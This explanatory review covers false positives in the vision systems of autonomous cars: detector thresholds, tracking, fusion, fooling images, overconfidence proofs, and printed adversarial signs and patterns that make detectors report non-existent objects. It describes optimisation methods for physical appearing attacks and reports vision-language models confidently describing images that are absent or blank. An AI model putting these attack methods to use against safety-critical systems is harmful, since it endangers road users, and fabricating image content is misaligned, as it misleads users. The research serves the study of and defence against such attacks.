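# Exploitable false positives in driverless cars and other safety-critical vision systems

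## How a car's vision system reports objects, and what a false positive is

Driverless cars, and many ordinary ones, use cameras and software to find the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and lane markings around them. The software relies on a deep neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training it on labelled pictures. The network sometimes reports an object that is not there, an error engineers call a false positive, and the car may brake for it. False positives can happen by accident, but people can also cause them deliberately with a printed poster, a projector or a laser. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) raised the possibility of "costly exploits" of this kind in driverless cars.

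How serious that possibility is depends on the several steps between the camera and the brakes, because a false report has to get through them before the car acts on it.

### From one camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car's forward camera takes a picture of a street with a van, a cyclist, and a bus shelter that has a life-size poster of a woman in a raincoat. The picture goes first to an object detector, a network that draws rectangular boxes around parts of the image and labels each with a class ("van", "pedestrian"). One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out promising regions and then classify them. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) notes that Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving, uses YOLO to detect traffic lights.

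YOLOv3, one of the detectors that Zhao and colleagues attacked, gives each box a "box confidence" for whether it contains any object and a list of class probabilities for which object it would be. The software reports the object only if both pass their thresholds. The newer YOLOv8x gives each box 80 class scores and uses the highest as the confidence score. In both detectors, the scores fall between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

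A detector produces far more boxes than there are objects. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran YOLOv8x over 21,831 street images and kept every box that scored at least 0.001. They got 3.34 million boxes, or about 153 per image, even after a step that removes near-duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring of several heavily overlapping boxes. The software therefore needs a much higher threshold to produce useful output. The default for this detector is 0.25. In the street picture, the van might score 0.94, the cyclist 0.71, the woman on the poster 0.66, and a dustbin that vaguely resembles a child 0.08. The default threshold would remove the dustbin, but the software would still report the woman on the poster as a pedestrian.

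The next step, tracking, links boxes from successive frames into the path of a single object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. For every object already on its list, the software predicts where the object should be in the next frame, then looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction. With the settings the paper takes from earlier work, an object joins the list only after the detector has found it in 6 consecutive frames, and leaves only after the detector has failed to find it for 60 frames, at 30 frames a second. The 6-frame requirement is meant to filter out occasional false positives. It would exclude a dustbin that scored above the threshold for a single frame, but not a poster that stays in view for three seconds. Once a false object has joined the list, it can stay there for two seconds without being detected again.

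Cars with other sensors also compare or combine what those sensors measure, a step called fusion. Lidar measures distance and shape by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three designs. Early fusion merges the raw data, mid fusion merges the features that networks extract from the data, and late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and then compares the conclusions. Early and mid fusion happen before detection, so not every car follows the order of steps described here. The paper argues that late fusion makes cross-checking easier, while in early and mid fusion a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined picture of the scene.

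Late fusion still needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. At the bus shelter, the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar measures a flat panel. If the designers require both sensors to agree, the car will respond to fewer false objects but miss more real ones. Accepting a detection from either sensor has the opposite effect.

The last stage is the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. In Gupta and Passerone's account, it works out which space is free, sets a short series of waypoints through that space, and turns them into commands for throttle, steering and brakes. The planner treats a false pedestrian's apparent location as space the car may not use. This can be harmless if the pedestrian appears to be on the pavement, because the car may slow only a little or not react at all, but dangerous if the pedestrian appears to be in the lane, because the car brakes.

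### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. Taylor and colleagues use a common rule that counts a reported box as correct if its overlap with a real object's box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A reported box that matches no real object is a false positive, and a real object that no reported box matches is a false negative.

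Published counts of false positives include some errors that would never make a car brake for an object that isn't there. A badly placed box around a real van counts as a false positive, and the van itself counts as a false negative. The same happens when a detector labels a car as a truck, unless the researchers group the two classes. Taylor and colleagues grouped them because they did not consider such mix-ups safety misses.

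Precision is the share of reports that are right, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. The table shows both at three threshold settings for an invented batch of frames containing 100 real objects.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
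|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 130 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 90/130 = 69% | 90/100 = 90% |
| 0.50 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 80/90 = 89% | 80/100 = 80% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 43 | 57/60 = 95% | 57/100 = 57% |

There is no column for true negatives because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, nobody can say how many non-objects an empty image contains. Researchers therefore can't calculate the "false positive rate" used for medical tests, which divides false alarms by all the cases where an alarm would have been wrong. They count false alarms per image instead.

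Going down the table, the detector produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for networks in autonomous vehicles, where a higher threshold raises precision and lowers recall. Raising the threshold can never add a detection, so recall can only fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises because low-scoring boxes are more often wrong, but this isn't guaranteed.

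Taylor and colleagues measured this trade-off by requiring their detector to miss no more than 20% of objects and counting the false alarms. It produced between 1.6 and 6.2 per image on photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 on night-time driving images. A threshold that they had set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Their detector was a general-purpose one trained on everyday photographs, so these figures are weak evidence of the rate in any car on sale. Still, at 30 frames a second, 1.6 false alarms per image would mean 48 every second, which helps explain why cars do not act on single frames. Even at a threshold of 0.001, between 11 and 18% of the objects had no matching box.

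Other designers accept more missed objects in exchange for fewer false positives. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one set of driving images and tried it on another. At the threshold they had chosen, about 13% of its reports were false, but it missed 58% of the objects. Which error to prefer depends on the harm each can cause, since an unnecessary slowdown is not as bad as a collision with an undetected pedestrian.

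It would be easier to choose a threshold if a score of 0.8 meant that the box was right 80% of the time. A network whose scores have this property is "calibrated", but *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues showing that the confidence scores of modern networks often do not match their accuracy. It adds that evaluations commonly just fix the threshold at 0.3 or 0.5. Researchers can correct the scores afterwards, but the correction may not hold in other conditions. Taylor and colleagues fitted a second model that converts a detector's output into a probability that the box is real. On ordinary driving images, its average error was about a tenth of a percentage point. In fog, 17% of the boxes to which it gave a probability of about 9% were real.

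### Errors that someone causes on purpose

So far nobody has been trying to fool the car. Researchers who do try have used two rather different methods.

One way to fool a network is to change a real picture slightly. Nguyen and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, in which a network labels a photograph of a lion as a library after changes too small for people to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example along these lines, as an input close to the original that gets a different answer from the model. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any input deliberately altered or created to make a network give a wrong answer.

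Nguyen and colleagues started with random static or abstract patterns and evolved them into images that people could not recognise as anything, but that a network labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. They called these fooling images. Any confident label for a fooling image is a false positive because no object is there, whereas a network fooled by a slightly altered stop sign misreads or overlooks a real sign.

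An appearing attack, which some papers call a creation attack, makes a car's vision system report an object that is not there. It can make the car brake suddenly at a place the attacker chooses. A hiding attack, which *DetectorGuard* (2021) also calls a false-negative attack, makes the system miss an object that is there, such as a stop sign or pedestrian. With a detector like YOLOv3, a hiding attack only has to push either box confidence or class probability below its threshold, whereas an appearing attack must raise both above their thresholds. A higher threshold therefore makes hiding attacks easier and appearing attacks harder, though an image that scores 0.99 still passes a threshold of 0.9.

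A faithful copy of a stop sign will make a car report a stop sign, but it will also stop human drivers, so it is a forgery rather than an appearing attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore counts an attack only if people do not perceive it as the target sign, and tests this with a user study. In the study, 21% of the people who saw the paper's own design took it for a normal sign, compared with 68% of those who saw a rival design that included the word STOP. The rival design fails this criterion even if it works well on a network.

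How much the attacker knows also matters. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's structure and training data, and can calculate which changes to an image will raise a given score. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box tests help find the worst case, but they assume knowledge that someone attacking a car on the road is unlikely to have, because manufacturers do not publish their networks.

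An attacker without access to a car's vision model usually tries a transfer attack, building the image on another model and then testing it on the car's system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, consider this the most realistic threat to commercial cars because there is no generally effective way yet to reverse-engineer their sign recognition. A success rate from a white-box experiment therefore doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a commercial car.

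### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The consequences of a false positive also depend on who is in charge of the car. The engineering standard SAE J3016 grades vehicles from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation under all conditions. The important distinction here is between driver assistance, where the system steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible, and a driverless car, where no human inside is ready to take over. Lane centring, which Gupta and Passerone place at level 2, is driver assistance. So is sign recognition that shows the speed limit on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of cameras for sign recognition at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

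If a driver-assistance system brakes for an object that isn't there, a driver who realizes this in time can press the accelerator. In a driverless car, nobody can do that, so the car keeps braking until its software drops the false object.

Driverless cars tend to carry more sensors. Electrek lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for the current, sixth-generation system of Waymo, the US robotaxi company, down from 29 cameras and five lidars in the previous generation. Gupta and Passerone list 12 cameras, eight lidars and six radars for Baidu's RT6, and 14 cameras with at least eight lidars and eight radars for Amazon's Zoox. Waymo (2026) describes its lidar and radar as backup for conditions in which a camera's view is limited. This mainly protects against missed objects. It does not necessarily mean that the car will use lidar or radar to reject a camera's false report, such as a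 pedestrian detected on a poster.

Tesla relies on 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar. Gupta and Passerone's table lists a radar for Tesla but also describes the car's perception as vision-only. If the description is right, the car has no data from a second kind of sensor to rule out a false object that persists in the camera images.

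## Why a network can be certain of an object that is not there

Concern about false objects in driverless cars goes back to December 2014, when Nguyen and colleagues published their fooling images. They were trying to evolve pictures that would match the classes of an image-recognition network and also be recognisable to people, with no intention of attacking anything. The network assigned the pictures to its classes, but people could not recognise most of them.

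The warning takes up one paragraph near the end of the paper. A security camera that relies on face or voice recognition might accept white noise in place of a face, and people nearby might not realise that anyone was attacking it. A web page might carry a background pattern that visitors overlook but that misleads a search engine about the page's topic. The last example, given in a single sentence, is driverless cars, a safety-critical product that uses the same kind of network. Nguyen and colleagues had worked only with image files and whole-image classifiers, so their warning about cars was conjecture.

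### Three ways of making a fooling image

Most of the experiments used AlexNet, a network that assigns a whole photograph to one of 1,000 classes such as "starfish" or "baseball". It was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and its top prediction was wrong for about 43% of new ones. Nguyen and colleagues also used LeNet, a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%.

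Two of their methods used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. The program stored the best image so far for every class. At each step it picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaced the stored image. The program needed the network's scores but no knowledge of how the network worked inside.

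The simplest version, direct encoding, treats every pixel separately. The program starts with random static and gives each number in the image a 10% chance of changing, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images still look like static.

Indirect encoding instead evolves a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one change to the formula can alter the whole picture. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other, and passing it through a sine wave produces repeating bands. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise, so Nguyen and colleagues thought it might produce recognisable images here too.

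The third method, gradient ascent, needs full access to the network. For every pixel, the program calculates whether making it brighter or darker would raise the score of the chosen class. It then changes each pixel slightly in that direction and repeats the process until the score reaches 99.99%.

Within 50 generations, direct encoding produced images for all ten digits that LeNet, the digit network, labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, though none looked like a digit. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images that scored 99% or more. With regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

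AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. A higher confidence threshold would have done little to stop the regular patterns. A threshold of 86.7% would reject half of the photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and still accept fooling images for about half of the classes.

The patterns contained features of the objects the network mistook them for. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated a feature, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure. If it had learned that a remote control is a single object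 with edges and a limited number of buttons, it should have been less confident about an image filled with buttons.

### The remedies they tried

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by training on the images that caused them. They added a "fooling images" class to the training set, trained a new network, and evolved new regular patterns against it. For digit recognition, they repeated this until they had trained and attacked fifteen networks. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in the new fooling images was above 97% for thirteen of the fifteen networks, including the last, and the lowest median was 72.5%.

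Retraining worked far better on ImageNet, where a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did so only because the researchers gave the new class 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class had. The protection may also be limited. When shown 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, the retrained network labelled 45 of them as products of the same picture-making formula. It had learned to recognise a style of drawing, so an attacker can avoid detection by using another style.

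They also tried an ensemble of three networks, averaging their scores for each image. Evolution still found images with an average of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Since no score can exceed 100%, each network must have given those images at least 70%. The median across all classes was 65.2%, lower than for AlexNet alone, but the researchers also stopped this search after 4,000 generations instead of 5,000. Two of the three networks, AlexNet and CaffeNet, had nearly the same design, and a more varied ensemble might have been harder to fool.

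How well fooling images transfer between networks matters more for cars. Nguyen and colleagues first tested pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values. On ImageNet, the two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the fooling images, but both gave it with at least 99% confidence in only 6.1% of cases. Networks of different designs agreed much less often. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

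With 1,000 classes, about 0.1% of labels would match by chance, so these networks share some weaknesses. A transfer rate of one in five might be enough for an attacker who can try many images. However, that rate includes matching labels at any confidence, even below a car's threshold. Nobody had optimised these images for transfer, and evolving an image against several networks at once, as in the ensemble experiment, might produce one that works on more networks.

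### Sorting every possible image into a class

Nguyen and colleagues suggested an explanation based on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. It can do this very well without estimating p(x), the probability of encountering an input like x.

Suppose a shop has a machine that tells apples from melons by weight. Apples weigh about 0.2 kg and melons about 1.5 kg, so the machine learns a boundary somewhere in between, and the further an item's weight is above that boundary, the higher the machine's confidence that it is a melon. If a 70 kg shopkeeper stands on the scales, the machine outputs "melon" with higher confidence than it has for any real melon. That answer is reasonable if the only choices are apple and melon, but nobody designed the machine to check whether 70 kg is a plausible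 weight for fruit.

An image classifier has the same problem, but its input is hundreds of thousands of numbers instead of one. It divides the space of all possible images among its classes. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, but the classifier labels every other point too. The region it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the region where the starfish photographs are, and an image deep inside the larger region can get a very high starfish score without resembling any of those photographs.

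A generative model estimates how probable an image is, p(x), as well as how probable a label is given the image, p(y|x), so it could in principle discount a confident label on an improbable image. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such models might be harder to fool, but they could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not work on images as large and varied as ImageNet's. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) later cited two studies that cast doubt on the idea, in which generative models gave high probabilities to inputs of a different kind from those they were trained on.

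### Why confidence can grow with distance

The hypothesis explains how a strange image can get a confident label. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

The proof depends on how a classifier produces its confidence scores. Its last layer gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

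confidence in class k = e^(score of k) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

With three classes and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the top class gets 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. If all three raw scores are multiplied by five, their order is the same and the top score is still twice the second. But the exponentials of 10, 5 and 0 are about 22,026, 148 and 1, so the top class now gets 99.3%.

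Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 102, 101 and 100 would also give 66.5%, so the confidence score does not indicate whether the evidence for all the classes was strong or weak.

The other part of the proof concerns the ReLU, an operation in many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every raw score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the weights don't change.

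Multiplying all the numbers in an input x by a growing factor α moves the input outwards in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, and a straight line cannot leave one of them and come back, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw score of class k is α × (v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for that class and a_k is its constant. As α grows, the constants become negligible, and the class with the largest v_k · x leads every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α. This pushes the top class towards 100%, as multiplying the scores did in the example with 2, 1 and 0.

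The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the theorem relies on multiplying an input by ever larger numbers. Pixel values must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

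The proof does not cover images with valid pixel values, so the researchers tested how much of the effect remains in them. They multiplied images of random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then made the images valid again by reducing every pixel value above 1 to 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still produced confidence above 95%.

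Two common corrections fail against inputs of this kind. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, so the input only has to move further out to reach the same confidence. A reject option makes the system refuse to answer when its confidence is low, but its confidence on these inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues found a form of training that helps. Half of the images in each training batch are noise. For each noise image, the training program searches similar images for the one that gives the network the highest confidence, then adjusts the network to spread its confidence on that image evenly over the classes. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested the network on noise images altered to make it as confident as possible. Average confidence on those images fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the 10% that an even spread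 would give, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall.

On photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those the network was trained on, average confidence was 76.4% both before and after the new training. A driverless car will meet unfamiliar objects far more often than noise, so a network that is suitably unsure about noise may still be badly overconfident on the road.

### Newer classifiers

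AlexNet is long out of date, and better networks might not share the problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper network of the same general family as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. They also increased the direct-encoding search from 8,000 trials per class to 50,000.

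Their own method, SPOOF, is simpler than either form of evolution. It starts with a black image, changes one colour value of one randomly chosen pixel, and keeps the change if the network's confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Regular patterns, 2014 budget | Direct encoding, 2014 budget | Direct encoding, 50,000 trials | SPOOF, 50,000 trials |
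|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

With the original number of trials, the AlexNet results are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%. With more trials, however, static fooled AlexNet almost completely, so the network seemed resistant in 2014 only because the search stopped too early.

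The vision transformer was the most easily fooled by static, reaching 95.1% confidence on a budget that took the other two networks barely past 25%. SPOOF needed to alter only 1 to 4% of the pixels, so its images are nearly black. The medians don't show that SPOOF failed on some classes, which lowered mean confidence to 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50. On the transformer, the mean was 99%.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with an extra class of 10,000 fooling images, but this gave much less protection than in the 2014 experiment. AlexNet's median for regular patterns fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. However, the comparison is biased against retraining, because they adjusted only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. Even this light retraining stopped direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to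 2.6%. SPOOF, with three times as many trials, still exceeded 97% on all three networks.

These results make it hard to argue that greater accuracy cures the problem. However, they do not cover the newest classifiers, since ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and ViT-B/16 from 2020. SPOOF also reads a confidence score after each of its 50,000 trials, which a passer-by showing a poster to a car could not do.

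### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so unlike AlexNet, they can reply that there is nothing to see. How often they do so varies enormously between models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about an image without supplying one. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models described details of the missing image, without expressing any doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions that testers commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Newer versions have since replaced these models, and a missing image is a different test from a fooling image. Still, these models could evidently produce a confident report from the wording of the question alone.

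*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine openly available models on blank images, which come a little closer to the 2014 experiments. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93 to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. Larger size did not prevent invented answers. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of cases in which the blank image affected the model but it still invented an answer rose from 25.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version to 40.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

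The kind of meaningless image seems to make little difference to how often the smaller of those two models answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the model answered 73% of questions about a black image, 74% about noise and 75% about plain grey. Noise does change the answers of some other models. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which offered "unknown" as a possible answer, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose it for 81% of heavily noisy images, but an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family never did.

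The same paper includes a test that bears more directly on false positives. The six models were given pictures in which one object had been replaced with a different one, and had to answer whether the original object was there. The right answer was always no, but the models answered yes between 27 and 63% of the time, even though the pictures were perfectly clear.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would fool a model. None of these experiments did, so they probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. They still show that training can make a large difference, since the newer Qwen family refuses nearly every blank image, while its predecessor often answered.

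### From whole pictures to boxes

A car's detector has to decide which parts of a picture contain objects at all, whereas AlexNet has to divide 100% among its 1,000 classes, none of which is "nothing". Detectors learn to separate objects from background, often using an "objectness" score like the box confidence in YOLOv3 (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*). Most of a street photograph is road, sky and walls, so the training pictures contain many regions that the detector should leave without a box. AlexNet's training included no examples of this kind.

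For cars, the ReLU theorem gives no reason to expect false objects more often than missed ones. An objectness score is a yes-or-no score, which ends up near 1 if its raw value grows without limit and near 0 if it falls without limit. A strange enough input could therefore make a detector certain either that an object is there or that nothing is.

Detectors can give high confidence scores to objects they were never trained to recognise. In an example from Lee, Park and Kang, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit such errors without altering an image or seeing the training data. To reduce these errors, they collected pictures of objects that resemble the trained classes but do not belong to them, and trained detectors to treat these objects as background. On test pictures of unfamiliar objects, this cut false detections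 by 82 to 91% for three detector designs trained on driving images.

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) tested how well software can pick out the false boxes that remain. They took a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and ran it on everyday photographs of objects outside its classes. The detector's confidence score was almost useless for identifying the false boxes, because a cut-off that kept 95% of the boxes from ordinary driving images also kept about 80% of those from the unfamiliar photographs.

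The paper's own method, PLUM, did much better, letting through 14 to 24% of the unfamiliar boxes at the same setting. It takes the numbers the network computes for the area inside a box, before the layers specialised for the known classes, and measures their distance from each class's average. It then ranks that distance only against familiar boxes of a similar size, and treats boxes that touch the edge of the picture separately. The giraffe scored 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse, but a zebra that looked like a horse still got through.

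Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself. Lee and colleagues used a standard benchmark that counts every box in the "unfamiliar" photographs as a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that up to 13% of the objects in those photographs belonged to familiar classes, such as cars, so the benchmark would have penalized a detector for correctly reporting a car. True performance is probably somewhat better than the published figures. However, PLUM's setting also flags about 5% of the boxes around familiar objects, which would be a serious drawback if the car then ignored them. Whether such a filter can safely reject objects in a moving car is a separate problem.

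Giraffes and zebras are real objects with legs and outlines, so these tests do not settle how a detector would respond to an evolved pattern. The 2014 experiments did not settle it either, because the fooling image filled the network's whole input. On a road, the image would be a small part of a larger scene, and the camera would see it from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's scores over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each static image, so the images could tolerate small shifts, but driving past a poster in the rain is a much harder test. A physical attack needs an image that keeps its high score through all these changes for long enough that the tracker accepts it. Researchers have since attempted this with printed signs that look like no real sign.

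## Printed signs and road markings that create false objects

The printer, daylight and the camera all change the numbers a network receives from a printed picture, whereas an image file reaches the network unchanged. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that patterns designed on a computer often stop working after even small changes of this kind. Researchers have since found ways to make patterns that survive printing, and a few of these patterns have made production cars display false signs.

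### What a printed pattern has to survive

Suppose a car's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view. A poster 60 cm across, a common size in these experiments, appears about 200 pixels wide when the car is 5 metres away, but only about 33 at 30 metres. Fine detail that raised the detector's score at 5 metres is lost at 30, so the pattern needs features of several sizes. It also has to work over a long stretch of road. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* mentions an earlier pattern whose range was so short that it would affect a moving car for less than half a second.

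The poster also looks narrower from the side. Clouds dull its colours, headlights cause glare, vibration blurs the camera's image, and printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can.

Attackers allow for all this by simulating it while they design the pattern. A program pastes the pattern into many street pictures, each time at a different place, size and angle, and adjusts it to raise the detector's score across all of them. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, write its objective as finding the pattern δ that maximises

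sum over all x and t of log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

Here x is a street picture without the pattern, t is a randomly chosen placement, and R is the software that pastes the pattern into the picture at that placement. The attacker wants the false report y*, such as "vehicle, at this spot", and p is the probability that the detector assigns to that report.

The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails completely at some placements. If one pattern scores 0.99 at 5 metres but 0.01 at 15 and 25 metres, and another scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 at the same distances, their average logarithms are about −3.07 and −0.46, so the program chooses the second. This suits an attacker, because a tracker ignores an object that appears in only one or two frames.

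*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* randomly varied rotation, perspective, brightness, contrast, colour and noise. It also added blur to imitate camera shake and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. The street picture in the background kept changing so that the pattern would not depend on a single scene.

The objective doesn't account for how the pattern looks to people, so the result is often garish, and later designs add a second term to address this. Optimizing the objective also requires access to the detector's internal calculations, so an attack on a car has to be a transfer attack.

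Appearing attacks transfer less reliably than hiding attacks. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* used the same method to make a hiding pattern and an appearing pattern against the detector YOLOv5, then tested both by filming them from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h. The hiding pattern worked in 96% of 824 frames, and the appearing pattern, which imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, worked in 60% of 630 frames. On four other detectors trained on the same signs, the hiding pattern worked 71 to 98% of the time and the appearing pattern only 12 to 55%. The paper's explanation is that a hiding pattern only has to destroy a sign's features, whereas an appearing pattern has to imitate them, and printing and photographing damage an imitation more.

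### The first printed attacks

Printed appearing attacks began as a secondary result in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Song, Eykholt and colleagues mainly wanted to make the detector YOLOv2 miss real stop signs, and their posters did so in over 85% of the frames of an indoor video. They also described a "creation attack", in which harmless-looking stickers made the detector report objects that did not exist. They presented the creation results as preliminary, and their main success rates are all for hiding stop signs.

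In the same year, in *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin and colleagues altered logos and advertisements so that a network read them as traffic signs. They printed the altered images, filmed them in drive-by tests, and reported success rates above 95%. The network only classified pictures of signs, which makes it easier to fool than a detector.

Zhao and colleagues attacked detectors directly, combining a long-range pattern and a short-range pattern in each print. They tested their hiding and appearing attacks at distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side, and reported success rates of up to 92.4%.

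Zhao's team also reported that their patterns transferred well to other detectors, but a later test of one pattern found the opposite. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* pasted a false stop sign supplied by the team into 1,000 street and everyday pictures at random sizes and angles. YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of them. Seven other detectors did so in 0.5% to 20.4%, averaging about 5%. An attacker who did not know which detector a car used would have little reason to expect this pattern to work.

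In the filmed tests in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the success of an appearing attack depended on distance, lighting and mounting height. In daylight, the false speed limit worked well between 10 and 15 metres but almost never beyond 25. At night, it worked best between 10 and 20 metres and usually failed within 10, which the researchers attribute to reflections. Mounting it 5.5 metres high instead of 1.5 raised its success rate from 60% to 100% within 10 metres but lowered the rate by 25 percentage points between 15 and 20 metres.

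The researchers also tested a 2021 model production car that recognised only speed limits. When they drove it past altered 40 km/h signs, the display did not show the limit. The car had missed or misread real signs. The researchers did not try the appearing attack on the car, so this test is not evidence that a print can make a production car report a sign where there is none.

### Generated pictures on a Tesla's display

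Better evidence came from a method that requires no optimisation. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, for incorrect stop signs, including a "blue stop sign", a "square stop sign" and a stop sign with "hello" written on it. They then ran the pictures through five detectors with the threshold at 0.5.

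The detectors still reported stop signs in most of the pictures. They reported one in 88% of the pictures that the image model DeepFloyd IF generated with the wrong text on the sign, and in 32% even when the description changed the shape, colour, text and pattern together. With all four changes, the rate was only 6% for pictures from another image model, DALL-E 2.

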